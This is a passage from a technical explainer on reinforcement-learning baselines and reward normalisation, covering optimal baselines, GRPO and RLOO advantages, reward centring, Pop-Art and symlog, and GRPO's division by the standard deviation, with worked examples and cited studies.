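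For reward B, $\mu = 1/40$ and $4\mu^2 = 0.0025$. If the algorithm credits each action with the whole return, the variance is 0.025 and the mean is 0.5. Dividing the variance and the squared mean by $4\mu^2$ gives contributions of 10 and 100. The algorithm can instead credit each action with only its own reward, because no action here affects later steps. The variance and the squared mean are then both 0.0025, and each contributes 1.

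| Reward, and what each action gets credit for | Contribution of the offset | Episodes needed without a baseline | Episodes needed with the mean as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whole return | 1 | 1,023 | 1,022 |
| C, whole return | 1,046,529 | 1,047,551 | 1,022 |
| B, whole return | 100 | 109 | 9 |
| B, own reward only | 1 | 1 | 0 (no noise) |

In the last case every episode gives the same estimate. A right action earns 0.1, which is 0.05 above the baseline, and has a score of $+1/2$. A wrong one earns 0, which is 0.05 below the baseline, and has a score of $-1/2$. Multiplying the score by the difference from the baseline gives 0.025 for both actions.

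At this point in training, a baseline helps only by removing an offset, so how much it helps depends on where the designer put zero. It is almost useless under A, where the mean return is already close to zero, but cuts the number of episodes needed about a thousandfold under C. If the designer had scored success as 101 and failure as 100, an agent without a baseline would need about ten billion episodes. No constant baseline gets A or C below 1,022 episodes, because success is rare. Under B, better credit assignment helps more than the baseline does. With the mean subtracted, the agent needs 9 episodes without it and 0 with it.

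### The baseline with the least variance

The mean return is the best constant here because both actions have the same squared score. In general they don't. Write $S$ for the score of the whole episode, a vector with one component per parameter. The total variance of the estimate $(R-b)S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\, \lVert S \rVert^2\big] - \lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2$$

The second term doesn't involve $b$. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives

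$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \lVert S \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S \rVert^2\big]}$$

This baseline is an average return in which each episode is weighted by its squared score. Episodes made of unlikely actions have large scores, so their returns affect the baseline more. It equals the ordinary mean only if the return and the squared score are uncorrelated.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding baseline for each state, which weights the expected return after each action by that action's squared score. The state value $V(s)$ is the same average without the weights. They also show what a wrong choice costs. For a constant baseline, the excess variance is

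$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S \rVert^2\big]\,(b - b^*)^2$$

Suppose an agent has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and takes the better one with probability $p$. The formula for $b^*$ then reduces to $1-p$, whereas the mean reward is $p$. The two are equal at $p = 1/2$, and the gap between them grows as the agent improves from there. At $p = 0.9$ the optimal baseline is 0.1 and the mean reward is 0.9. With the optimal baseline, the estimate is 0.09 whichever action the agent takes, so its variance is zero. The variance is 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0576 with the mean reward as the baseline, so subtracting the mean makes the variance 64 times as large as subtracting nothing.

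Dayan had found this two-action rule in 1990. For general rewards, it weights each action's expected reward by the probability of the other action. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver and Tao (2001) wanted to reconcile this rule with the common practice of subtracting the average reward. They studied tasks that never end, where the aim is a high long-run average reward. A discount factor $\gamma$ limits how far ahead each action gets credit. They proved that the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In a three-state example, it was about 0.6 times the average reward at $\gamma = 0.4$ and almost equal to it at $\gamma = 0.99$. With long horizons, so many rewards follow each action that their sum is only weakly related to the size of the action's score.

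Greensmith and colleagues reach the same conclusion in more general terms, finding that the mean is a good baseline when the return and the squared score are nearly independent. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe the state value as the baseline that minimises variance, but this is true only under that condition.

Some recent papers return to weighted baselines. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighted average for a language model's whole answers. Computing a squared score for every answer takes a lot of compute, and Xu and Ding mention a simpler method that weights each reward by the answer's length. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested a weighted leave-one-out baseline against PPO, GRPO and two other methods at a fixed learning rate. The weighted baseline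 had the least noise relative to signal and the best accuracy on all four benchmarks. It also accounts for a penalty on drifting from the original model, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

If baselines mattered only through variance, two baselines with the same variance would train equally well. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this with the baselines $b^* + \epsilon$ and $b^* - \epsilon$, which have equal variance because the excess variance depends on $(b-b^*)^2$.

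Their main test was a bandit, a task with a single state and one action per episode, with three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent started out badly: it chose the best action less than 1% of the time and the worst about 88% of the time. It learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. With one logit per action, this amounts to

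$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\, \frac{r(a) - b}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

for the action $a$ that the agent took, while the other logits stay put. The division by $\pi_\theta(a)$ makes updates after unlikely actions very large.

With the lower baseline, $b^* - 1/2$, the policies quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one that pays 0.7. With the higher baseline, $b^* + 1/2$, all 15 runs reached the best action, though more slowly. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, even a poor one, and repeating it reinforces it further. When the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took.

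The minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ failed in some runs, and Chung and colleagues proved that it can leave the agent stuck on a suboptimal action. In their proof, $b^*$ starts at about 0.57 and falls towards 0.5 while the agent keeps choosing the action with reward 0.7. That reward is always above the baseline, so each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, and there is a positive probability that the agent never tries anything else. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates have more variance, but the agent reaches the best action with probability 1. Updates then favour only the best action and penalise the other two, so every update helps. Choosing such a baseline in practice would require already knowing the two highest rewards, but the result shows that the signs of the updates can matter more than their variance.

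A simpler case has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline gives rewards of 2 and 1, so both actions look good. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the share that settled on the worse action rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1 prevents runs from settling on the worse action.

The same pattern appeared in a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms, where the agent had to pass through rooms with lesser goals to reach the best goal. Low baselines made the policy deterministic sooner, and with the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Higher baselines gave better returns, but the agent didn't fully converge to the best policy.

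Ordinary policy gradient is less fragile than natural policy gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that in the two-action case it converges to the better action with any fixed baseline, but it can still be very slow. On the three-action bandit, some runs with the low baseline had not found the best action by the end of training, even from a uniform start. In the four rooms, the baseline had a weaker effect than with natural policy gradient. In one comparison there, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but lowered its returns, so a high baseline can't be recommended in general.

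### How the state value restrains natural policy gradient

In the three-action bandit, the state value was a reliable baseline even though it did not give the least variance. Mei and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. They prove that natural policy gradient with the true state value as its baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, and that its expected shortfall after $t$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the method has a positive probability of failing to reach that policy.

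Reduced variance can't be the reason. Without a baseline, the mean squared size of the update is

$$\sum_a \frac{r(a)^2}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The state value replaces $r(a)$ by $r(a) - V$ in this sum and adds some bounded terms. The result still grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty.

What the baseline changes is the speed at which the agent can talk itself into a choice. Suppose that by bad luck it picks the same mediocre action $a$ over and over. Without a baseline, the action's logit rises by at least a fixed amount each time, so the probability of doing anything else, $1 - \pi_\theta(a)$, shrinks exponentially. The sum of those probabilities over all future steps is then finite, which leaves a real chance that the agent never tries another action. With the state value as baseline and rewards between 0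 and 1, the policy's average reward approaches $r(a)$ as the agent becomes more certain. More exactly,

$$r(a) - V \le 1 - \pi_\theta(a)$$

so the updates shrink as $a$ takes over. The probability of trying something else now falls no faster than $1/t$. Since the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ is infinite, the agent is certain to try another action eventually. When it finds a better one, the average reward rises above $r(a)$ and the mediocre action starts to lose probability. Mei and colleagues describe this as making the updates less aggressive.

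Ordinary policy gradient already has this restraint, because its update for a chosen action contains the factor $1 - \pi_\theta(a)$ from the score, which shrinks as the action becomes more likely. Even with no baseline and a constant positive reward, the probability of choosing any other action therefore falls only as $1/t$. This is why the proofs of permanent failure apply to natural policy gradient and not to ordinary REINFORCE with a softmax policy. Rules that change the probabilities directly, such as linear reward-inaction, lack this protection and can settle permanently on a worse action if it succeeds often enough.

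A guarantee of eventual success may also have little practical use. In one simulation by Mei and colleagues, the agent had 20 actions and very noisy rewards. It initially chose the second-best action 88% of the time. That action had an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best, and the agent took about eight million updates to switch to the best one. The theory also uses the true state value, which a real agent has to estimate.

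### Estimating a baseline for each prompt

In language-model training, the expected reward varies greatly between prompts. If a model solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10%, no single constant is close to both mean rewards, so practical methods estimate a baseline for each prompt separately.

The most common estimate is GRPO's group mean, $\bar R$. It includes the reward of the very answer it is scoring and so breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. RLOO avoids this with a leave-one-out mean:

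$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The difference turns out to be harmless. As Bay and Yearick show in two lines, the group's total reward is $R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so its mean is $\bar R = \frac{1}{G}\big(R_i + (G-1)\,b_i\big)$, and

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

With groups of eight, every advantage is 7/8 of its leave-one-out value, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference. Han and Hu conclude that RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, are practically the same algorithm. The scaling would matter only if group sizes differed between prompts, since prompts with smaller groups would then count for less.

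A group mean is a slightly noisy estimate of the expected reward. At the start of the ten-step task, a leave-one-out baseline from groups of eight makes the average squared update from each episode one seventh larger than the exact mean would. A more serious weakness of using group means is that a group produces no update when all its episodes receive the same reward.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, identify a subtler effect of those groups. Averaged over all groups, the group mean is a fair estimate of the model's success rate $p$. Among the groups that are not unanimous, and so contribute to training, it isn't. A mixed group of eight contains at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 1/8, even if the model solves the prompt one time in a hundred. For right-or-wrong rewards, the average of the group mean over mixed groups is

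$$\mathbb{E}[\bar R \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the baseline averages 14.9% with groups of 8 and 5.2% with groups of 64, counting only groups with both right and wrong answers. It is therefore too high on hard prompts, where the success rate is below one half, and too low on easy ones. Yang and colleagues argue that, as a result, the model learns too little from right answers to hard prompts and is penalised too lightly for wrong answers to easy ones.

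The bias doesn't by itself point the gradient in the wrong direction. A unanimous group would have contributed nothing, so dropping it leaves the sum of the updates unchanged. If the trainer replaces the dropped groups with fresh prompts, as DAPO does, the average update grows by a constant factor but keeps its direction, as long as the trainer doesn't divide by the spread. For example, at a 5% success rate with groups of eight, a right answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.83 rather than 0.95, which reflects the factor of 7/8 that applies to every prompt. Most of the distortion falls on wrong answers in mixed groups, whose average advantage is −0.145 rather than −0.05. This larger penalty makes up for the wrong answers in unanimous groups, which get none.

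Yang and colleagues correct the bias by using training history to give hard prompts more weight and easy ones less. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Since the average gradient already pointed in the right direction, the improvement may come from the extra weight on hard prompts rather than from removing a bias.

Xu and Ding's method avoids groups by keeping a running estimate of each prompt's success rate. It samples one answer at a time and subtracts the estimate from that answer's reward. It updates the estimate only afterwards, so the baseline can't depend on the answer being scored. Old results count for less as the policy changes. One answer is enough for an update, and training doesn't have to wait for the slowest answer in a group. The model still learns nothing from a prompt it never solves, because the estimate falls to zero and so does the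 advantage.

With Qwen3-8B, this method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five hard mathematics benchmarks, scored by majority vote over 32 answers. The method also normalises advantages across the whole batch and chooses prompts of intermediate difficulty more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the baseline's effect.

Of these options, only a critic can change its estimate partway through an answer. In the ten-step task, the delayed-sum reward pays B's total only after step ten. With the mean return as baseline, every logit then needs 9 episodes for signal to equal noise. A perfect critic accounts for how many actions have been right so far, so only the later actions add noise. The first logit still needs 9 episodes, the second needs 8, and the last needs none. The same critic helps much less under reward A. The first logit still needs 1,022 episodes and the last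 needs 511, because the agent rarely reaches the last step without a mistake.

Critics make errors in practice, but these add noise, not bias, as long as the algorithm uses the critic only as a baseline and keeps the observed return. Venkatraman and colleagues used critics in this way to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and compared them with the group mean. An ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs.

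They then gave the critic information that the policy didn't have. On the program task, the critic received the other three answers in the group and their rewards, and it now beat the group mean. The largest gain over an ordinary critic came on Sudoku, where the critic received the completed grid and so no longer had to solve the puzzle to evaluate a move. These results come from two or three runs per setting.

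The same work also mixes the two kinds of baseline, with the weight chosen so that the mixture best predicts the observed rewards. The mixture moves towards the leave-one-out mean when the critic predicts badly, and towards the critic's estimate for each token as the critic improves. Across several reasoning tasks, the mixture improved on an ordinary critic and matched or beat the group mean.

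## Shifting and rescaling the reward itself

Trainers subtract a baseline after the rewards have been summed, so it doesn't change the task. They can also alter the rewards before summing them. Some subtract a constant from the reward at every step, and many divide rewards or returns by a running measure of their size. People often call all of these normalisation, and one piece of code may do two of them at once. But subtracting a constant at every step can change which behaviour is best, while subtracting a baseline or dividing by a single positive number does not.

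### How a constant per step changes the task

Suppose an agent can choose between two routes, with no discounting. The long route takes three steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, while the short route takes one step to an exit with a reward of 0.

| Operation | Long route | Exit | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | long |
| Subtract a baseline of 0.6 from the return | 0.4 | −0.6 | long |
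| Subtract 0.6 from each step's reward | −0.8 | −0.6 | exit |
| Divide every reward by 2 | 0.5 | 0 | long |

The per-step subtraction lowers the return of the long route by 1.8 and that of the exit by only 0.6. Any constant above 0.5 makes the exit better. In general, subtracting $c$ from the reward at every step lowers the return of a $T$-step episode by $cT$. In the ten-step task $T$ is always 10, so subtracting 0.05 from reward B at every step would lower every return by 0.5 without changing the best policy.

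A designer may add a penalty for each step to make the agent hurry. An algorithm that automatically subtracts the average reward can remove this incentive. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward zero, and an agent that wanders forever does as well as one that goes straight to the goal.

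Subtracting the average reward in effect changes the objective from reward per episode to reward per step. This is harmless in the two-route example because the average reward per step can't exceed 1/3. But if the exit is worth 0.5, the long route still earns more per episode while the exit earns more per step. Any mixture of the two routes then has an average reward between 1/3 and 1/2, and subtracting more than 1/4 from each step's reward makes the exit the better choice.

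The two aims can produce very different behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to move forward quickly, with a reset and a penalty of 10 whenever a robot was about to fall. In the first version of the task, only rewards before the reset counted. In the second, the task continued after the reset and later rewards counted too. They then tested the policies from both versions in the second version. On the Humanoid robot, the actor-critic algorithm SAC earned a reward of 8.0 per step with about 164 resets in 10,000 steps when trained on the second version, compared with 6.2 per step and one or two resets when trained on the first.

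### Centring rewards in tasks that never end

In a task with no episodes, such as managing a queue of jobs, every policy receives the same number of rewards over any period. Subtracting $c$ from each reward therefore lowers every policy's average reward by $c$ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With discounting, it lowers the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy.

Centring is therefore safe here, and it makes the critic's job much easier. Naik and colleagues start from a known decomposition of the discounted value of a state:

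$$V^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde V(s) + e^\gamma(s)$$

The first term contains the policy's average reward per step, $\bar r$, and is the same in every state. The second measures how much better or worse the state is than average, and the third vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Only the differences between states help the agent choose actions, but the first term can be far larger than those differences. In one example, an agent cycles through three states and receives a reward of 3 once per cycle. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centring, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so a 1% error in the critic's estimates is no longer large enough to obscure the differences.

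The simplest way to centre rewards is to keep a running average of them and subtract it from each new one. When the data come from a different policy than the one the algorithm is evaluating, that average reflects the wrong policy, so Naik and colleagues adjust the estimate using the critic's prediction errors instead.

They tested the method mainly with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. On a queueing task, the learned values grew from about 5 at $\gamma = 0.5$ to 1,434 at $\gamma = 0.999$ without centring, but stayed below 0.6 with it. Performance got worse as $\gamma$ approached 1 only without centring. When the researchers added a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards, ordinary Q-learning behaved differently for each constant, while the centred version learned equally well with all of them.

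In policy-gradient methods with a critic, centring the reward serves a different purpose from a baseline. The common offset cancels out of every advantage, so centring leaves the policy's ideal update unchanged. Without centring, though, the critic has to learn the offset, and its errors pass into the advantages.

Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in 15 never-ending robot tasks. With their usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, that adds 10,000 to every state's value, in tasks where good policies typically earn fewer than 15 points per step. On the five tasks with automatic resets, PPO's improvement over a random policy shrank by 28% to 70%, even though these runs normalised their advantages. With centring, the same offset changed PPO's results by less than 4% on all five tasks.

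Centring also helped without an artificial offset. It improved PPO by an average of 8.5% across the 15 tasks and DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, by about 11% across six Atari games. SAC improved by an average of 158%, but nearly all of that came from one task where it had learned almost nothing without centring, and the average across the other 14 tasks was 7%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 still hurt performance in many tasks, a less favourable result for large discount factors than Naik and colleagues reported. On a modified four-legged robot, SAC's advantage over a random policy fell by about 41% with or without centring.

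A constant shift can also change how an agent explores. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, show that for agents that pick the action with the highest estimated value, shifting the rewards is equivalent to starting with different estimates. A negative shift makes untried actions look better than they are, so the agent tries them, while a positive shift makes them look worse, so the agent keeps to what it knows. A negative shift made Q-learning much faster in a maze with a reward only at the goal. Their proof that a shift of $b$ leaves the best policy unchanged adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to every value, which assumes that the rewards never stop. That assumption fails in a maze that ends at the goal, but a negative shift is still harmless there because the best policy is already to reach the goal quickly.

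### What a change of scale does

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so it doesn't change which policy is best, whether or not the task has episodes. Stable-Baselines3, a popular software library, divides rewards by a running estimate of how much discounted returns vary. Naik and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean reward as well, but only for tasks that never end.

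The reward's scale still affects training, but it often changes the size of the policy's updates less than in plain REINFORCE. Many trainers use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the effect of multiplying the whole policy loss by a constant largely cancels.

A critic that learns by minimising squared error is more sensitive to the scale of the reward. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that when the returns double, plain gradient descent makes updates twice as large in the network's last layer and four times as large in the earlier layers. The earlier layers' updates depend on the prediction error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the returns. A learning rate that suits one task can therefore be useless on another whose returns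 are much larger or smaller.

The best policy depends on the reward's scale when the objective contains a second term, such as an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, or a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from a reference policy. In a one-step task with an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\eta}$. With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, and $\eta = 0.5$, it picks the better action 88% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes it pick that action practically always, and dividing them by ten makes it do so only 55% of the time. A KL penalty works the same way, except that each action's exponential is multiplied by its probability under the reference policy.

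### Reward clipping and Pop-Art

Reward scale was a clear problem in the Atari games, because their scores differ by orders of magnitude. In 2015, DQN learned dozens of these games with one set of training settings. To make this possible, it clipped every reward to lie between −1 and 1.

Unlike rescaling, clipping treats large and small rewards differently, so it can change the best policy. It has no effect in Pong, where rewards never exceed the clipping limits. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, but clipping turns both into 1. An agent choosing between one such ghost and two pellets would earn more points from the ghost (1,600 against 50) but more clipped reward from the pellets (2 against 1). When all rewards are at least 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect as many as possible, regardless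 of their size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this fits the design of many Atari games, which explains why clipping generally works well on them.

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to keep the real rewards. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the critic's targets. The network learns a normalised value $n(s)$, and the actual prediction is

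$$V(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu$$

Changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would otherwise change every prediction, even those that were already right. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer so that $n(s)$ becomes $(V(s)-\mu')/\sigma'$, where the primes mark the new statistics. Suppose the network predicts 2 with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the statistics move to $\mu' = 10$ and $\sigma' = 4$, the normalised value becomes −2, and the prediction is still $4 \times (-2) + 10 = 2$.

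They compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games, using Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. The typical gradient size varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art. Overall scores were similar, with Pop-Art doing at least as well as clipping on 32 games and a median gain of 0.4%, but behaviour on individual games changed a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it went after the valuable mothership, while the agent trained with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute Pop-Art's lower score there partly to short-sightedness, since a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards more than a dozen seconds or so ahead.

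Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, carried the method over to policy gradients. The policy's update uses

$$\frac{G - \mu}{\sigma} - n(s) = \frac{G - V(s)}{\sigma}$$

where $G$ is the return. The mean cancels, so for the policy Pop-Art amounts to dividing the advantage by $\sigma$, and subtracting $\mu$ helps only the critic.

"Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt" trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games at once. Scale matters more in this setting because games with large returns dominate the shared network. Clipping rewards only partly solves this, since a game that gives rewards often still produces larger returns than one that gives them rarely. The agent therefore kept a separate mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns for each game. Dividing by a different $\sigma$ for each game changes how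 much each game counts in training, which was the intended effect.

| Median score across 57 games, as a share of human performance | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Atari researchers later moved to compressing the critic's targets with a function that shrinks large values more than small ones. Several leading agents, including Agent57, used this approach, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It had performed significantly better than Pop-Art in an earlier comparison.

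### Dividing by the range of returns

Rare rewards cause problems for any method that divides by a standard deviation. At the start of the ten-step task, reward A's return has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so dividing by it multiplies everything by 32. Most batches contain no successes, so their only variation comes from the critic's errors. If these errors are around 0.001, dividing by their standard deviation makes them about as large as a real success would be without normalisation, and the policy then follows noise.

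*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which avoids this. The agent learns a model of its environment, trains its policy on imagined episodes, and uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. It divides the advantage by $\max(1, S)$, where $S$ is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch. Using percentiles keeps a few exceptional episodes from shrinking all the other returns.

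With a floor of 1, the algorithm scales large returns down but never scales small ones up. Under reward A with no critic error, $S$ is zero while fewer than 5% of episodes succeed, and it can't exceed 1 after that. The divisor is therefore always 1, so a success keeps its full size and an error of 0.001 stays at 0.001.

The floor also helps the agent explore. DreamerV3 uses an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.0003. While the agent can't reach any reward, returns are close to zero and the bonus keeps the policy random. Once rewards become common, they outweigh the bonus. Hafner and colleagues argue that normalising advantages instead gives returns a fixed weight relative to entropy, whether or not the agent can reach any reward, and that this can amplify noise enough to stop exploration.

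The reward's unit therefore still matters. If a designer scored success as 0.001 instead of 1, the floor would leave it at 0.001, and the entropy bonus could compete with it even after the agent had learned to succeed.

Hafner and colleagues removed components of DreamerV3 one at a time on 14 tasks. Return normalisation was among the most useful on average, behind one part of the world model's training objective. Each component, including return normalisation, was critical for some tasks and made no difference on others.

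### Tests on control tasks and games

In the largest test of normalisation in policy-gradient methods, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 design choices. For each option, they looked at the 95th-percentile score among agents using it, which approximates what a user would get after moderate tuning.

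Normalising the advantages within each small batch made little difference. Normalising the critic's targets mattered much more. It was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but it clearly hurt performance on Walker2d. The researchers weren't sure why, but suspected that the normalisation changes how fast the critic learns.

The weak effect of advantage normalisation may be partly due to the study's design. The learning rate varied along with the other choices, so a well-chosen rate could make up for a bad scale. These robots also receive a reward at nearly every step, so the result is weak evidence about rare or terminal rewards.

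In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added five of DreamerV3's techniques to PPO. They tested them on 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on 35 control tasks whose total reward always lies between 0 and 1,000. With clipped rewards, PPO did about equally well with and without the techniques. With raw rewards, using all five raised PPO's performance to slightly below what it achieves with clipping. On the control tasks, where the rewards were already well scaled, the techniques made PPO worse.

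Most of the benefit on raw rewards came from symlog, which compresses the critic's targets:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\, \ln(|x| + 1)$$

Symlog compresses a return of 1,600 to about 7.4 and a return of 25 to about 3.3. The algorithm reverses the compression before it uses the critic's predictions, so symlog, unlike clipping, leaves the agent's goal unchanged.

Dividing by the percentile range had a much smaller effect. On its own, it helped slightly with raw Atari rewards and hurt slightly with clipped ones. Sullivan and colleagues found that it worked best together with PPO's usual advantage normalisation. If that normalisation is applied after the division, it cancels it almost exactly, because dividing by a batch's standard deviation removes any common factor. The test may therefore understate the effect of dividing by the percentile range.

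More recently, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) varied the reward scale in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. With rewards 1,000 times larger, an actor-critic algorithm called A2C scored 0.002, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Adding Pop-Art raised the score to 0.996. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, A2C stayed close to random play with or without Pop-Art.

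Luo also tested Disco103, an update rule found by automated search. It scored at least 0.8 on Catch at every reward scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the original. The rule carries a memory from one update to the next, and when Luo repeatedly reset that memory to zero, Disco103 no longer worked well with rewards below the original scale. In a small version of Breakout, it worked at all five tested scales even without the memory.

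## Dividing by the spread when answers are marked right or wrong

Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but GRPO divides by a different number for each prompt, depending on how often the model currently solves it. This changes how much each prompt counts in training, and the effect can be calculated exactly when a checker marks answers right or wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this reweighting is a flaw.

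### Two groups of eight

For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$ and mean reward $\bar R$, GRPO's advantage for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}$$

and every token of the answer gets this same advantage. If $k$ of the answers are right and rewards are 1 and 0, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", keeps the numerator and drops the division.

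| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantages without division (right, wrong) | Advantages with division (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantages in a group with one right answer. It only doubles them when half the answers are right, because the standard deviation is at its maximum of 1/2.

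Dividing by the spread also makes the reward's scale irrelevant, just as subtracting the mean removes its offset. If a wrong answer gets 0, the advantages are the same whether a right answer gets 0.001, 1 or 1,000.

The ten-step task has only one "prompt", so dividing by the spread acts as an automatic learning rate. When a group of eight contains a success under reward A, the division makes the update three times as large. With groups of 64, it would make the update eight times as large.

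### The size of the update

Training sets usually contain thousands of prompts, and what matters then is how large each prompt's update is compared with the others. Let $s_i$ be the score of answer $i$, summed over its tokens, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average scores of the right and wrong answers. The update for the prompt is the average of $A_i s_i$ over the group. The $k$ right answers each have advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, so together they contribute $\bar s_+$ times $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$. Since $\sigma^2$ is $k(G-k)/G^2$, that factor is simply $\sigma$. The $G-k$ wrong answers each have advantage $-k/(G\sigma)$ and contribute $-\sigma\,\bar s_-$ in the same way. The update is therefore

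$$\sigma\,\bar s_+ - \sigma\,\bar s_- = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any group size and any network, as long as the batch is fresh enough that clipping has no effect.

The difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and the update is this difference multiplied by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. An even split gives the largest multiplier in both cases, but the division narrows the gap between even and lopsided groups. With one right answer in eight, the multiplier is 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 for an even split. If the two groups have equally large score differences, the lopsided group's update is therefore 66% as large as the even group's with the division and 44% as large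 without it.

### From the success rate to its arcsine

The identity describes a single group. Averaging it over many groups reveals what the algorithm is trying to maximise. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. By the same logarithm rule that produced the policy gradient, the average score of a right answer is $\nabla_\theta p / p$. Scores average to zero over all answers, so the average score of a wrong answer must be $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. The difference between them is

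$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} + \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}$$

In a very large group, $\sigma^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. Without the division, the multiplier $\sigma^2$ cancels the denominator and leaves $\nabla_\theta p$, the gradient of the success rate. With the division, only the square root cancels:

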